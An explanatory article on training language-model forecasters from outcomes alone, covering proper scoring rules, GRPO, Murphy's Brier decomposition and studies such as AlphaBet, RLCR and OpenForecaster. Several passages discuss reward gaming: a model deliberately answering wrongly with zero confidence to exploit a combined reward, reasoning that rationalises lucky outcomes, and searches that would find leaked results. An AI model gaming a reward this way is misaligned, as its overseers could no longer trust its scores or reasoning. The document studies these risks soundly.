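# Does luck average out when AI forecasters are trained only on outcomes?

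## The argument that luck averages out, and what it assumes

Probabilistic forecasting means giving a probability to an event before anyone knows whether it will happen. Weather services have forecast rain this way for decades, and in the 2020s researchers began to build forecasters from large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model receives a question about the future along with some news, generates reasoning (its chain of thought), and ends with a probability, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass.

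One way to train a forecasting model is to use outcomes alone, without grading its reasoning. The developers score each probability against what later happened, and they adjust the model so that outputs like the better-scoring ones become more likely. An outcome-only reward is easy to obtain, because events eventually provide the answers, and it cannot inherit a judge's prejudices. But the reward also depends on chance. A model that gives rain a 70% chance for good reasons will seem wrong on about three days out of ten. Another that gives 95% because it has confused two cities will earn a high reward if it happens to rain. Training then reinforces this lucky reasoning, which is unsound but earns a reward because the outcome happened to favour its conclusion.

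A natural argument is that luck averages out over thousands of questions, because undeserved rewards and penalties should cancel and leave the expected score. With the right scoring formula, the expected score is highest only for beliefs that are calibrated and make full use of the evidence, so enough training should produce sound reasoning. Part of this argument is a theorem with a three-line proof. The rest depends on how much data there is, whether the world stays stable, and several facts about how models learn, so the argument can hold for some forecasters and not others.

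### The training loop

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical question: would the Trump administration announce, before 1 March 2026, that it was suspending or ending the 50% tariff on imports from India? The model receives only news articles from 15 January 2026 or earlier, because all the events are over before training begins and later articles could reveal the outcome. It generates its reasoning and then a probability. A separate process, the resolver, uses later articles to record the outcome as 1 (yes) or 0 (no), without access to the forecast or the reasoning. A formula calculates a reward from the forecast and the outcome, and the training algorithm uses that reward to change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The process then repeats with other questions.

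A language model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same question can yield a different chain of thought and a different forecast each time. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over all its possible outputs, and a rollout is one sampled output, including its reasoning and forecast. A policy-gradient method adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with rewards above a baseline more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several rollouts for the same question, eight in the tariff study, and uses their average reward as the baseline. Subtracting this average from a rollout's reward estimates its advantage, which is how much better it scores than the policy's average on that question.

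In symbols, if R is the reward of a rollout τ, π(τ) the probability the policy gives it, and b the baseline, the average update follows

E[(R − b) ∇ log π(τ)],

which is the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. A baseline that does not depend on the rollout has no effect on this average, because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one and cannot all rise together. It only makes the individual updates less erratic. (A group mean contains the rollout's own reward, and this shrinks the average update to seven eighths of its size when there are eight rollouts, with no change of direction.) GRPO in its original form also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, a step that Turtel and colleagues omit because it can distort the incentive.

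To see the effect of luck, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6 and the model produces four rollouts, with forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each rollout's reward is minus the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.10 |
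| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| 0.6 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.02 |

When a single event happens, the largest push goes to 0.8, and when it doesn't, to 0.2. The correct forecast, 0.6, gets the largest push only in the last column, where 60% of the events happen.

Extra rollouts do not average out luck, because all the rollouts for one question share one outcome. Luck has to cancel across questions instead. In the tariff study, 200 training steps with a batch size of 32 give at most 6,400 outcomes, however many rollouts the model generates, and those outcomes come from different questions. An update on Indian tariffs also shifts the model's forecasts on other trade disputes, so luck can cancel across different questions, but only among those the model treats as alike.

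### Why the true probability has the best expected score

Everything so far depends on the formula for the reward, and meteorologists learned early how a bad formula corrupts forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could do well by "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to analyse the score than the weather. He proposed a score that gives them no reason to do so. In its modern form the Brier score is (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y the outcome, 0 or 1. Lower is better, and training uses its negative as the reward. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out twice as large.)

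Let q be the true probability that y = 1. The expected score of a report r is then

E[(r − y)²] = q(r − 1)² + (1 − q)r²

= r² − 2qr + q

= (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is and does not depend on the report r. The term (r − q)² is zero when r = q and positive otherwise. So only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

If q = 0.7, a report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 expected from an overconfident report of 0.9. Yet the overconfident report gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Its expected score is worse because it does much worse when the event doesn't happen, scoring 0.81 against 0.49. By the theorem, a report of exactly 0.7 has the best expected score, but nearby reports do almost as well. A report of 0.75 worsens the expected score by only 0.0025,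 while luck on a single event moves the honest forecaster's score between 0.09 and 0.49.

Two plausible alternatives fail to make the true probability the uniquely best report. One rewards the forecaster with the probability it gave to whatever happened. With q = 0.7, a report of 0.7 then scores 0.58 on average and a report of 1 scores 0.7, so the rule rewards claiming certainty. The other gives one point whenever the side the forecaster favoured comes true. Under this rule the true probability scores as well as any other report, but not better than others on the same side of 50%, so 51% and 99% score the same.

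Gneiting and Raftery state the general definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (technical report 2005, journal version 2007). A forecaster who reports the distribution P when the true distribution is Q has expected reward S(P, Q). The scoring rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if they are equal only when P = Q. The one-point rule above is proper but not strictly proper.

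The logarithmic score, which goes back to I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952), is the best-known strictly proper rule besides the Brier score. Its reward is y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r), the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The expected reward is q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r), and its slope, q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = q. Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic score has no lower bound, so a forecaster who gives probability 0 to an event that then happens receives minus infinity. Developers therefore clip the reported probabilities. If they keep them between 0.001 and 0.999, the worst possible reward is about −6.9.

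There are infinitely many such rules, and they all work the same way. A truthful forecaster's expected reward, plotted against q, is a curve. For the Brier reward, the curve is −q(1 − q), which sags in the middle. The expected reward of a forecaster who always reports r is a straight line that touches the curve at q = r and lies below it everywhere else. Any strictly convex curve (one that sags and has no straight stretches) yields a strictly proper rule in the same way. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the first general result of this kind to McCarthy in 1956, and the use of the rules as a foundation for subjective probability to L. J. Savage's *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971).

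For training purposes, the "true probability" q of a tariff announcement in the proof is how often events like it happen, given the evidence the model receives. A model with better evidence would have a different q.

### Calibration is only half of it

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Two calibrated forecasters can still differ in accuracy. Suppose half of all questions have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and the evidence shows which is which. A forecaster who ignores the evidence and always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happen, and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who uses the evidence to report 0.9 or 0.1 is also calibrated, but has a better expected score of 0.09.

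The difference between them is evidence-sensitivity, or how much forecasts differ between cases when the available evidence differs. Brier's ten sample forecasts of rain illustrate this with real weather. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster repeating one number would do best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) write in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* that someone who states the long-run frequency every day is well calibrated but "clearly useless" once that frequency is known.

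Allan Murphy separated the two qualities inside the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Sort the forecasts by their value. Let Pₖ be one such value, wₖ the share of forecasts that have it, fₖ the frequency of the event on those occasions, and f the frequency of the event overall. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where reliability is Σ wₖ(Pₖ − fₖ)², resolution is Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)², and uncertainty is f(1 − f). Reliability, despite its name, measures a fault. It is the penalty for poor calibration, and zero is perfect. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends on the events alone. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers an easier way to read the terms. Replace each forecast by the frequency that actually went with it: reliability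 is how much the score improves. Resolution is how far those corrected forecasts then beat a forecaster who always states the overall frequency.

Here are four forecasters on the questions from the example.

| Report on the likely / unlikely half | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
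| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The timid forecaster who reports 0.7 and 0.3 is badly calibrated but still far better than the calibrated one who always reports 0.5. The last forecaster separates the cases perfectly but gets every one backwards. A table that translates each reported probability into a corrected one would turn either the timid or the last forecaster into the ideal one, but it couldn't help the forecaster who always reports 0.5. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

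All of this also applies to scores other than the Brier score. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that every strictly proper score splits into a calibration part and a part they call refinement. Jochen Bröcker shows in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that better-informed forecasts do better on the resolution term.

This is why, according to the argument, training on outcomes should teach more than calibration. Averaged over all questions, the expected Brier score is lowest when each report equals the probability given that question's evidence. A model that lumps different cases together scores worse by the variance of the true probabilities within the lump, 0.16 in the example. But calibration is easier to learn than telling cases apart. A model can improve its score a good deal by learning that most of the things people ask about do not happen. In the tariff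 study, 27% of the training questions resolved to yes, so a constant answer of 27%, which requires no reading of the questions, would have a Brier score of about 0.197 on them, against 0.25 for a constant 50%.

### The argument, step by step

Set out in full, the argument has seven steps, and after the opening theorem each one brings in a premise of its own.

1. On any question, the probability that the evidence supports has a better expected score than any other report. This is the theorem above. It needs a strictly proper rule and a resolver that records outcomes correctly. If the resolver got 5% of outcomes backwards at random, the best report for an event with probability 0.9 would be 0.86.

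2. Over many questions the average score approaches the expected score, and luck cancels. This is the law of large numbers, and the premise is enough data. A hundred questions that all hang on one election contain much less than a hundred questions' worth of luck to average over. There must also be enough outcomes for the flexibility of the model, because a model that can memorise the training answers gets a perfect score on them by reporting 0 and 1.

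3. What held on average in training holds for the questions the model meets afterwards. That takes a stable world. A forecaster trained during ten years of low inflation may be calibrated for those years and badly off in the eleventh, and more examples from the same ten years will not help.

4. The best forecasts are among those the model can produce. Gneiting and Raftery describe the classical version of the whole argument: fit a statistical model by maximising its average score, and as the sample grows the fitted parameter approaches the true one. The result presupposes that there is a true parameter for the fit to find. If the model cannot express the truth, training can at best find a compromise, and different strictly proper rules may favour different compromises.

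5. Each update raises the expected score on average. A plain policy gradient with small steps has this property. Practical algorithms add rescaling, limits on the size of updates, or a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and each addition can turn the average update in another direction. Turtel and colleagues left out that penalty because it trades forecast quality against closeness to the old model.

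6. The updates eventually reach the best policy. For this the policy has to keep exploring, since the algorithm learns only from rollouts that it samples. If a good way of reasoning has bad luck early on and its probability falls close to zero, the evidence that would vindicate it never arrives. Training can also come to rest at a policy that no small change improves, though a large change would.

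7. A policy whose forecasts are the best available reasons soundly. Here the premise is a link between good scores and good reasoning. The reward depends on the final number and the outcome, so two rollouts that end in 0.3 earn the same reward even if one weighs the evidence and the other recites nonsense.

More outcomes help directly only with the second step. If a forecaster fails because another step doesn't hold, more questions won't necessarily fix it, even though training on more of them is the obvious response to any complaint about luck.

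The last step also differs from the first six. Those steps, if they hold, show that training produces the right numbers, while the last one infers sound reasoning from the right numbers. A defender can argue that only sound reasoning produces the right numbers consistently on hard and varied questions, because shortcuts eventually fail. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the questions and the model, so no property of the scoring rule can prove it.

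### Who relies on the argument

Developers of outcome-trained forecasters rely on at least the first six steps when they expect training on a proper score to produce good probabilities. For example, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the log score because it "incentivizes calibrated probabilistic predictions", and applies the resulting update to every word of the reasoning.

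The most careful statement of the theoretical part comes from a neighbouring problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check of the result supplies the reward: 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem, 0 for a wrong one. A guess that happens to be right earns as much as knowledge, and an admission of doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to state a confidence c along with its answer, and they subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. With a = 1 for a correct answer and a = 0 for a wrong one,

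reward = a − (c − a)².

The method is called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rewards at the extremes of confidence: 1 for a correct answer with full confidence, 0 for a wrong answer with zero confidence, and −1 for a wrong answer with full confidence.

Adding the two terms looks risky. A model could answer wrongly on purpose, state a confidence of zero, and be perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues prove that this does not pay. If an answer is correct with probability p, the identity from Brier's score gives an expected reward of

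p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

For any answer, the best confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. The answer then earns p² on average, which grows with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer earns nothing.

This guarantee would fail under the log score. An answer with an even chance of being right and an honest confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero that a deliberately wrong answer earns. An honest attempt does better than a deliberately wrong answer only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that the guarantee extends to other bounded proper scores if correctness is given enough weight. A rule that is ideal for eliciting probabilities can therefore be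 harmful when it is combined with something else in a reward. The problem does not arise for a pure forecaster, because it cannot choose the event it forecasts.

The researchers tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. One set of 20,000 questions required the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from some questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Accuracy was about the same under both rewards, 63.0% with RLVR and 62.1% with RLCR, but expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, was 0.37 with RLVR and 0.03 with RLCR. On six other datasets, the error was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with RLVR and 0.40 for the untrained model.

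Those numbers are impressive for calibration but more modest for evidence-sensitivity. The RLVR model's Brier score of 0.37 is what a model that is right 63% of the time would get by assigning 100% confidence to every answer. RLCR lowered the score to 0.21, but a model with RLCR's accuracy that gave 62% confidence every time would already score about 0.235, so a constant confidence could produce most of the improvement. The rest reflects some ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, since a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

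The comparison with forecasting has limits, because these questions already have answers. As Damani and colleagues note, once the model has given its answer, the objective probability that it is right is 0 or 1. The uncertainty comes from the model's limited information and computing power. A forecaster also faces uncertainty in the world itself, so its rewards contain luck that no amount of competence could remove. The theorem also concerns only where the expected reward is highest. It doesn't establish whether a given training run gets there, or what the chain of thought looks like when it does.

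### Who doubts it

In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field from August 2026, Xu, Tang and colleagues accept the theory of proper scores but doubt that training on them is good for the reasoning. They write that outcome-only rewards are sparse and noisy, and give little indication of which search or inference helped. In some set-ups, these rewards may also encourage base-rate policies, like that of the forecaster who always says 27%. A strictly proper score ranks such a policy below one that uses the evidence. But the base rate is easy to find, and the further gain from reading the evidence is small compared with the noise, so a finite training run may stop at the base rate.

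Their most serious worry is that rewarding a forecast on a single realised outcome can induce "outcome-rationalizing reasoning". When an event happens, the update strengthens any reasoning that pointed towards it, even if the evidence available at the time did not support that reasoning. In the table of four rollouts, when the event happened, the forecast of 0.8 was reinforced more than the correct forecast of 0.6, and so was whatever reasoning led to 0.8.

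A defender can reply that this is ordinary luck. Reasoning that leads to an unjustified 0.8 is rewarded when the event happens but penalized more when it does not, and over enough questions the penalties outweigh the rewards. This reply holds when the habit recurs across many questions with independent outcomes. It is weaker when a rationale is so specific that it applies to only a few events, or when a model trains repeatedly on the same events, because the penalties that should correct the habit may never come. Xu and colleagues present the mechanism as a possibility and report no experiment that isolates it. They suggest that rewards based on how often the outcome occurs in similar situations might weaken it, though any such frequency is a noisy estimate.

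They also ask for a test that follows from Murphy's decomposition. It would compare a trained forecaster with the untrained version after a simple statistical correction to its probabilities, giving both the same data and computing budget. If the corrected version does as well, training has improved only the reliability term, and the score doesn't show that the model has learned to reason better about the evidence.

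Reading the chain of thought does not easily settle the matter. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent can produce coherent steps and then a conclusion that those steps do not support. This mismatch is particularly hard to detect in forecasting, because nobody yet knows the right answer when the model gives its own.

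## AlphaBet: a forecaster that improved from outcomes alone

If the argument is right, a model rewarded only for its forecasts should get better at forecasting new events, partly by using evidence better. The strongest evidence that this can happen comes from AlphaBet, which Ye, Zhang and colleagues describe in *ALPHABET* (2026). They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open language model, to search for news, read it and state probabilities. The reward depended only on the forecasts and the outcomes, apart from small penalties for badly formatted answers and calls to tools that don't exist.

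### How the training works

The questions come from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Most have more than two possible answers, such as which of several candidates will win an election. AlphaBet forecasts each event on several dates before the question resolves. On each date, it can search an archive of news articles dated no later than the forecast, read the ones it finds, and run short calculations. It then gives a probability for every possible answer. In the main version, the model starts afresh on each date, with more news available than the time before.

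Ye, Wang and colleagues present this environment, Forecast-Dojo, in a 2026 paper of the same name. The environment contains 18.8 million articles and lets researchers replay past events as if the outcomes were still unknown.

The reward for each forecast is its negative Brier score. This is Brier's original version, which sums the squared errors over all possible answers and ranges from 0 to 2. Training uses GRPO with 16 rollouts for each question and date, without dividing by the spread of the rewards. The update applies to everything the model wrote during a rollout, including its search queries, so a search that leads to a better forecast becomes more likely.

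The training set has 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and forecast date, with dates from August 2025 to February 2026. The test set has 230 events from March to May 2026, with 797 such combinations. GLM-4.5-Air came out on 28 July 2025, so it could not have memorised any of the outcomes.

### Two ways to fall short of the ideal forecast

A forecaster that does its own research can fail because it doesn't find the important article, or because it finds the article and misjudges it. Proposition 1 in the AlphaBet paper separates these failures. Let q be the probability that the whole archive supports on a given date, h the probability supported by the articles the model found, and p the probability it reports. For a yes/no question and the modern Brier score, the expected shortfall from the ideal forecast is

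E[(q − p)²] = E[(q − h)²] + E[(h − p)²].

The term with q and h is the information gap, and the term with h and p is the reporting gap. There is no other term because h is the average of q over all situations where the model would have found the same articles, so the differences between q and h average to zero. Ye and colleagues prove a similar split for every strictly proper score and any number of possible answers.

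Suppose an article in the archive reports whether a committee chair supports a bill. The bill has a 90% chance of passing if she does and a 10% chance if she doesn't, and both cases are equally common. A model that misses the article should forecast 50%. If it forecasts 70%, its information gap is 0.4² = 0.16 and its reporting gap is 0.2² = 0.04. A model that finds the article but still forecasts 50% has no information gap and a reporting gap of 0.16, even though its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The reporting gap therefore includes failure to adjust forecasts to the evidence as well as poor calibration.

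The best possible policy closes both gaps, so rewarding the final forecast also rewards good research, in principle. The proposition does not show that training will find this policy. A better score also does not guarantee that both gaps shrank, since one could have grown while the other shrank by more.

The proof also requires that the articles the model finds contain no information about the outcome that wasn't available on the forecast date, and that the forecast contain no information about the outcome beyond what those articles provide. The second condition would fail if the model remembered the result from its original training, but GLM-4.5-Air's release date rules that out. The first is harder to guarantee, because a publisher can add the result of a vote to an old article without changing its date. Forecast-Dojo used another language model to screen for such leaks, but only in the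 15 most relevant articles for each event, and AlphaBet can search far beyond those. Any remaining leaks are a particular problem here because training would reward the searches that find them.

### The results

Ye and colleagues tested AlphaBet on Forecast-Dojo's later events and on 343 questions from FutureX, a separate forecasting benchmark. They compared it with the untrained model and with two other methods applied to the same model, BLF and OpenForecaster. BLF involves no training and prompts the model to keep an explicit record of its beliefs as it researches. OpenForecaster trains the model on outcomes; Chandak, Goel and colleagues introduced it in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's favoured answer was correct, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

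| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| Untrained model | 41.6% (36.6–46.9) | 0.731 (0.685–0.777) | 51.3% (47.0–55.5) | 0.612 (0.561–0.664) |
| BLF | 45.8% (40.5–51.4) | 0.671 (0.630–0.711) | 51.1% (45.9–56.2) | 0.592 (0.547–0.639) |
| OpenForecaster | 42.8% (38.0–48.1) | 0.765 (0.719–0.809) | 52.6% (48.5–56.7) | 0.583 (0.545–0.622) |
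| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% (42.1–52.3) | 0.668 (0.619–0.714) | 53.2% (48.7–57.7) | 0.540 (0.494–0.590) |
| AlphaBet | 50.5% (45.3–55.9) | 0.626 (0.574–0.677) | 57.9% (53.4–62.4) | 0.528 (0.483–0.576) |

AlphaBet has the best score in every column. On Forecast-Dojo, its Brier score is close to the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, but well behind the betting market's 0.498. The market may have had information that the archive lacks. AlphaBet also picks the right answer more often. Making the model more or less confident would not change which answers it favours, so it has learned more than calibration.

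The intervals account for luck in which questions are in the test, but not for variation between training runs. BLF's result is another reason for caution, because on Forecast-Dojo it achieves more than half of AlphaBet's improvement without any training, though averaging four forecasts before scoring gives it an advantage. On FutureX it achieves only about a quarter of AlphaBet's improvement.

Some of the filters Ye and colleagues used to select events for Forecast-Dojo depend on the outcome, which also complicates the result. They dropped events in which the market had been almost certain of the correct answer, but kept those in which it had been almost certain of a wrong one. They also required active betting on the winning answer, which removes many victories by obscure candidates. The training and test events went through the same filters, so a model could raise its score by learning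 the patterns these filters created. FutureX questions didn't go through them, and AlphaBet still improved there by 0.084, so those patterns cannot explain the whole gain.

### Better articles or better judgement?

To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues separated the research from the forecasting. They saved the articles and search results that the untrained model and AlphaBet had each found, and removed all the reasoning and predictions. Then they gave these collections to four models, or readers, which had to forecast without searching. Two of the readers, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no connection with AlphaBet's training. The readers also forecast from the question alone. These are the Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo:

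| Reader | No articles | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Every reader forecasts better from AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016, and all four differences are statistically significant. This is good evidence that outcome rewards improved the research itself, because AlphaBet can't have tailored its searches to the habits of GPT-5.6 Terra. However, the readers may have done better because they had more articles rather than better ones, or because some articles leaked the outcome.

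Most of AlphaBet's improvement comes from better judgement. With the same articles, its forecasts beat the untrained model's by about 0.06, roughly four times the gain from finding better articles. More than half of that advantage (0.035) remains when neither model has any articles. In that case, the untrained model does worse than a forecaster who gives every answer the same probability (0.801 against 0.771), while AlphaBet does about as well as that forecaster. So AlphaBet learned, in part, to stop making guesses that worsened its score when it knew little.

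The rest of AlphaBet's advantage depends on the evidence. The untrained model's articles improve its own forecasts by 0.099, while the same articles improve AlphaBet's by 0.123. AlphaBet may gain more because it is better at distinguishing strong evidence from weak, or because it no longer overreacts to whatever it reads. The Brier scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The untrained model scores 0.702 in this experiment but 0.731 in the main test, while AlphaBet scores about the same in both. A likely reason is that unusable answers get the worst possible score in the main test but count as equal probabilities here. If about 2% of the untrained model's answers in the main test were unusable, that would explain the difference. In that case, over a quarter of AlphaBet's headline gain on Forecast-Dojo would come from learning to give usable answers.

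### More dates, but not more outcomes

AlphaBet's training set has 3,965 tasks but covers only 1,028 events. Forecasts for the same event share one outcome, just as rollouts for the same question do, so luck can average out over only 1,028 outcomes.

Training on several dates still helped. Ye and colleagues trained another version on the same 1,028 events using only one date per event, with the dates spread evenly across the early, middle and late parts of the events. On Forecast-Dojo, this version scored 0.668, worse than the full version's 0.626. The full version's advantage was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. On FutureX, the advantage was 0.012, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

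The gain probably comes from practice with more varied evidence. It cannot come from more luck averaging out, because both versions learned from the same outcomes. The version with one date also repeated each task almost four times as often for the same amount of training, which gave it more chances to memorise answers.

A version of the model that carried a notebook from one date to the next scored slightly worse, at 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.545 on FutureX. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because each date has its own reward, so the model is not rewarded for writing a note that improves a later forecast.

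### Future-as-Label: learning to judge a fixed set of articles

Turtel and colleagues report another success in *Future-as-Label*, where they trained Qwen3-32B, also an open model, with the logarithmic score. Their model receives a fixed selection of news and does not search, so training can improve only its judgement. The 5,120 training questions have forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and all test questions have later ones. The researchers fixed the training procedure in advance and did not pick the best version afterwards, which makes the result more credible.

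On 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, the Brier score fell by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179 on the modern scale, and expected calibration error halved, from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 questions that the researchers generated, the Brier score fell by 19%, from 0.243 to 0.198, and calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.060. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped little or not at all. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times larger, which had Brier scores of 0.211 and 0.226 on the two sets.

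But the untrained model was hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, so it was easy to improve on. Squaring the calibration error gives a rough minimum for Murphy's reliability penalty, which suggests that better calibration could account for about half of the gain on both sets. A constant forecast can do even better when most answers are no. If the generated questions had the same share of yes answers as the tariff study's, always forecasting that share would score about the same as the trained model. Turtel and colleagues do not compare their model with a constant forecast, so their scores are weaker evidence than AlphaBet's swap of articles and readers that a model responds to the evidence it is given.

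### OpenForecaster: a worse score after training

OpenForecaster also learns from outcomes, but on Forecast-Dojo it worsened the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.765. Chandak and colleagues designed it for open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. They argue that yes/no questions give noisy rewards because unsound reasoning still has a 50% chance of leading to the right answer. On an open-ended question, unsound reasoning rarely leads to the right name.

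The model gives one answer and its confidence c. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p + p² − (c − p)².

This is the reward that Damani and colleagues use, plus an extra point for a correct answer. The best confidence is still c = p. The extra point matters on hard questions. Without it, an answer with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. With the extra point, the same answer earns 0.11, so training favors attempting an answer more strongly. When Chandak and colleagues trained the model without the extra point, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% when they included it.

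In their own tests, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on the Brier score for 302 open-ended questions about later events.

For the comparison with AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 52,183 new questions of this kind. During training, the model received zero to five fixed news passages and could not search. In the test, it had the same search tools as AlphaBet but made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, fewer than the untrained model's 12.4. Ye and colleagues suggest that it did worse than AlphaBet because it had never learned to research. It had become better at judging evidence but collected less of it, which widened the information gap.

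This is plausible, but searching less does not necessarily make forecasts worse. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to search and forecast with a Brier reward. Its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question while its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. However, the model did not use evidence especially well. Its final score on yes/no questions was 0.254, slightly worse than always saying 50%, while the market scored 0.189. In a comparison of 12 models on Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues found that the number of searches was only weakly related to how much a model's forecasts improved as an event approached, while the amount of new evidence the model wrote down predicted the improvement much better.

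OpenForecaster's poor score also has a simpler possible explanation. It gives a probability for only one answer, so Ye and colleagues had to divide the remaining probability equally among the others. Suppose there are eight candidates, of whom two have chances of 45% and 40% and the other six have 2.5% each. A forecaster who reports all these probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.63. If she can report only the favourite's 45%, the runner-up is assigned less than 8%, and the expected score worsens to 0.75. The format alone can make the score 0.12 worse, which is more than three times the amount by which OpenForecaster trailed the untrained model.

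The other results fit this explanation. Accuracy depends only on which answer a model favours, and OpenForecaster's accuracy on Forecast-Dojo was slightly higher than the untrained model's. Its Brier score was also better on FutureX, where it answered in a different format (0.583 against the untrained model's 0.612). Giving OpenForecaster the articles that AlphaBet found would help distinguish the two explanations, but Ye and colleagues did not do this.

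### Better use of evidence is not yet better reasoning

AlphaBet's results support the part of the argument about forecasts. About a thousand outcomes were enough to improve both its search for evidence and the probabilities it drew from that evidence, and the improvement carried over to later months and another benchmark. But the argument also depends on a link between good scores and good reasoning, and the swap experiment deliberately removed the reasoning. It measured whether AlphaBet's articles and final probabilities were better, so the reasoning between them could have improved, stayed the same or become worse.

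In one example, Chandak and colleagues asked a model who would give Harvard one week to hand over records about its exchange visitors. Before training, its answer was Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, with 95% confidence. After 800 training steps, its reasoning identified the question as being about the Secretary of State, and its answer was Marco Rubio, with 70% confidence. This was correct and scored 0.91 out of a possible 1. The new reasoning was an important improvement, but it also included the false claim that Rubio had been Secretary of State in 2024, which did not lower the score.

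Such errors may be common in forecasts that turn out to be right. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 forecasting runs by advanced models on 30 Polymarket questions and checked the errors by hand. Runs with errors, such as overstated evidence or unsupported changes in probability, predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes cannot reveal errors in the process, but this is too strong, because the 150 runs share only 30 outcomes and counting correct predictions ignores how confident they were. A sample this small could easily miss a modest advantage for sound reasoning, which might still affect what a model learns over thousands of questions.

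## American football win probabilities: how much data it takes to outweigh luck

Whether luck cancels out over a thousand questions depends on the size of the error that training has to correct. Suppose each event has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster always reports 0.7 while another always reports 0.8. The overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score on about 70% of questions. But her score is better by only 0.05 on those questions and worse by 0.15 on the rest, so on average it is worse by 0.01.

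To find out how many questions it takes for that 0.01 to show, let p be the true probability, y the outcome and p + δ the mistaken report. On one question, the two Brier scores differ by

(p + δ − y)² − (p − y)² = δ² + 2δ(p − y).

The average of y is p, so the last term averages to zero and the expected gap is δ².

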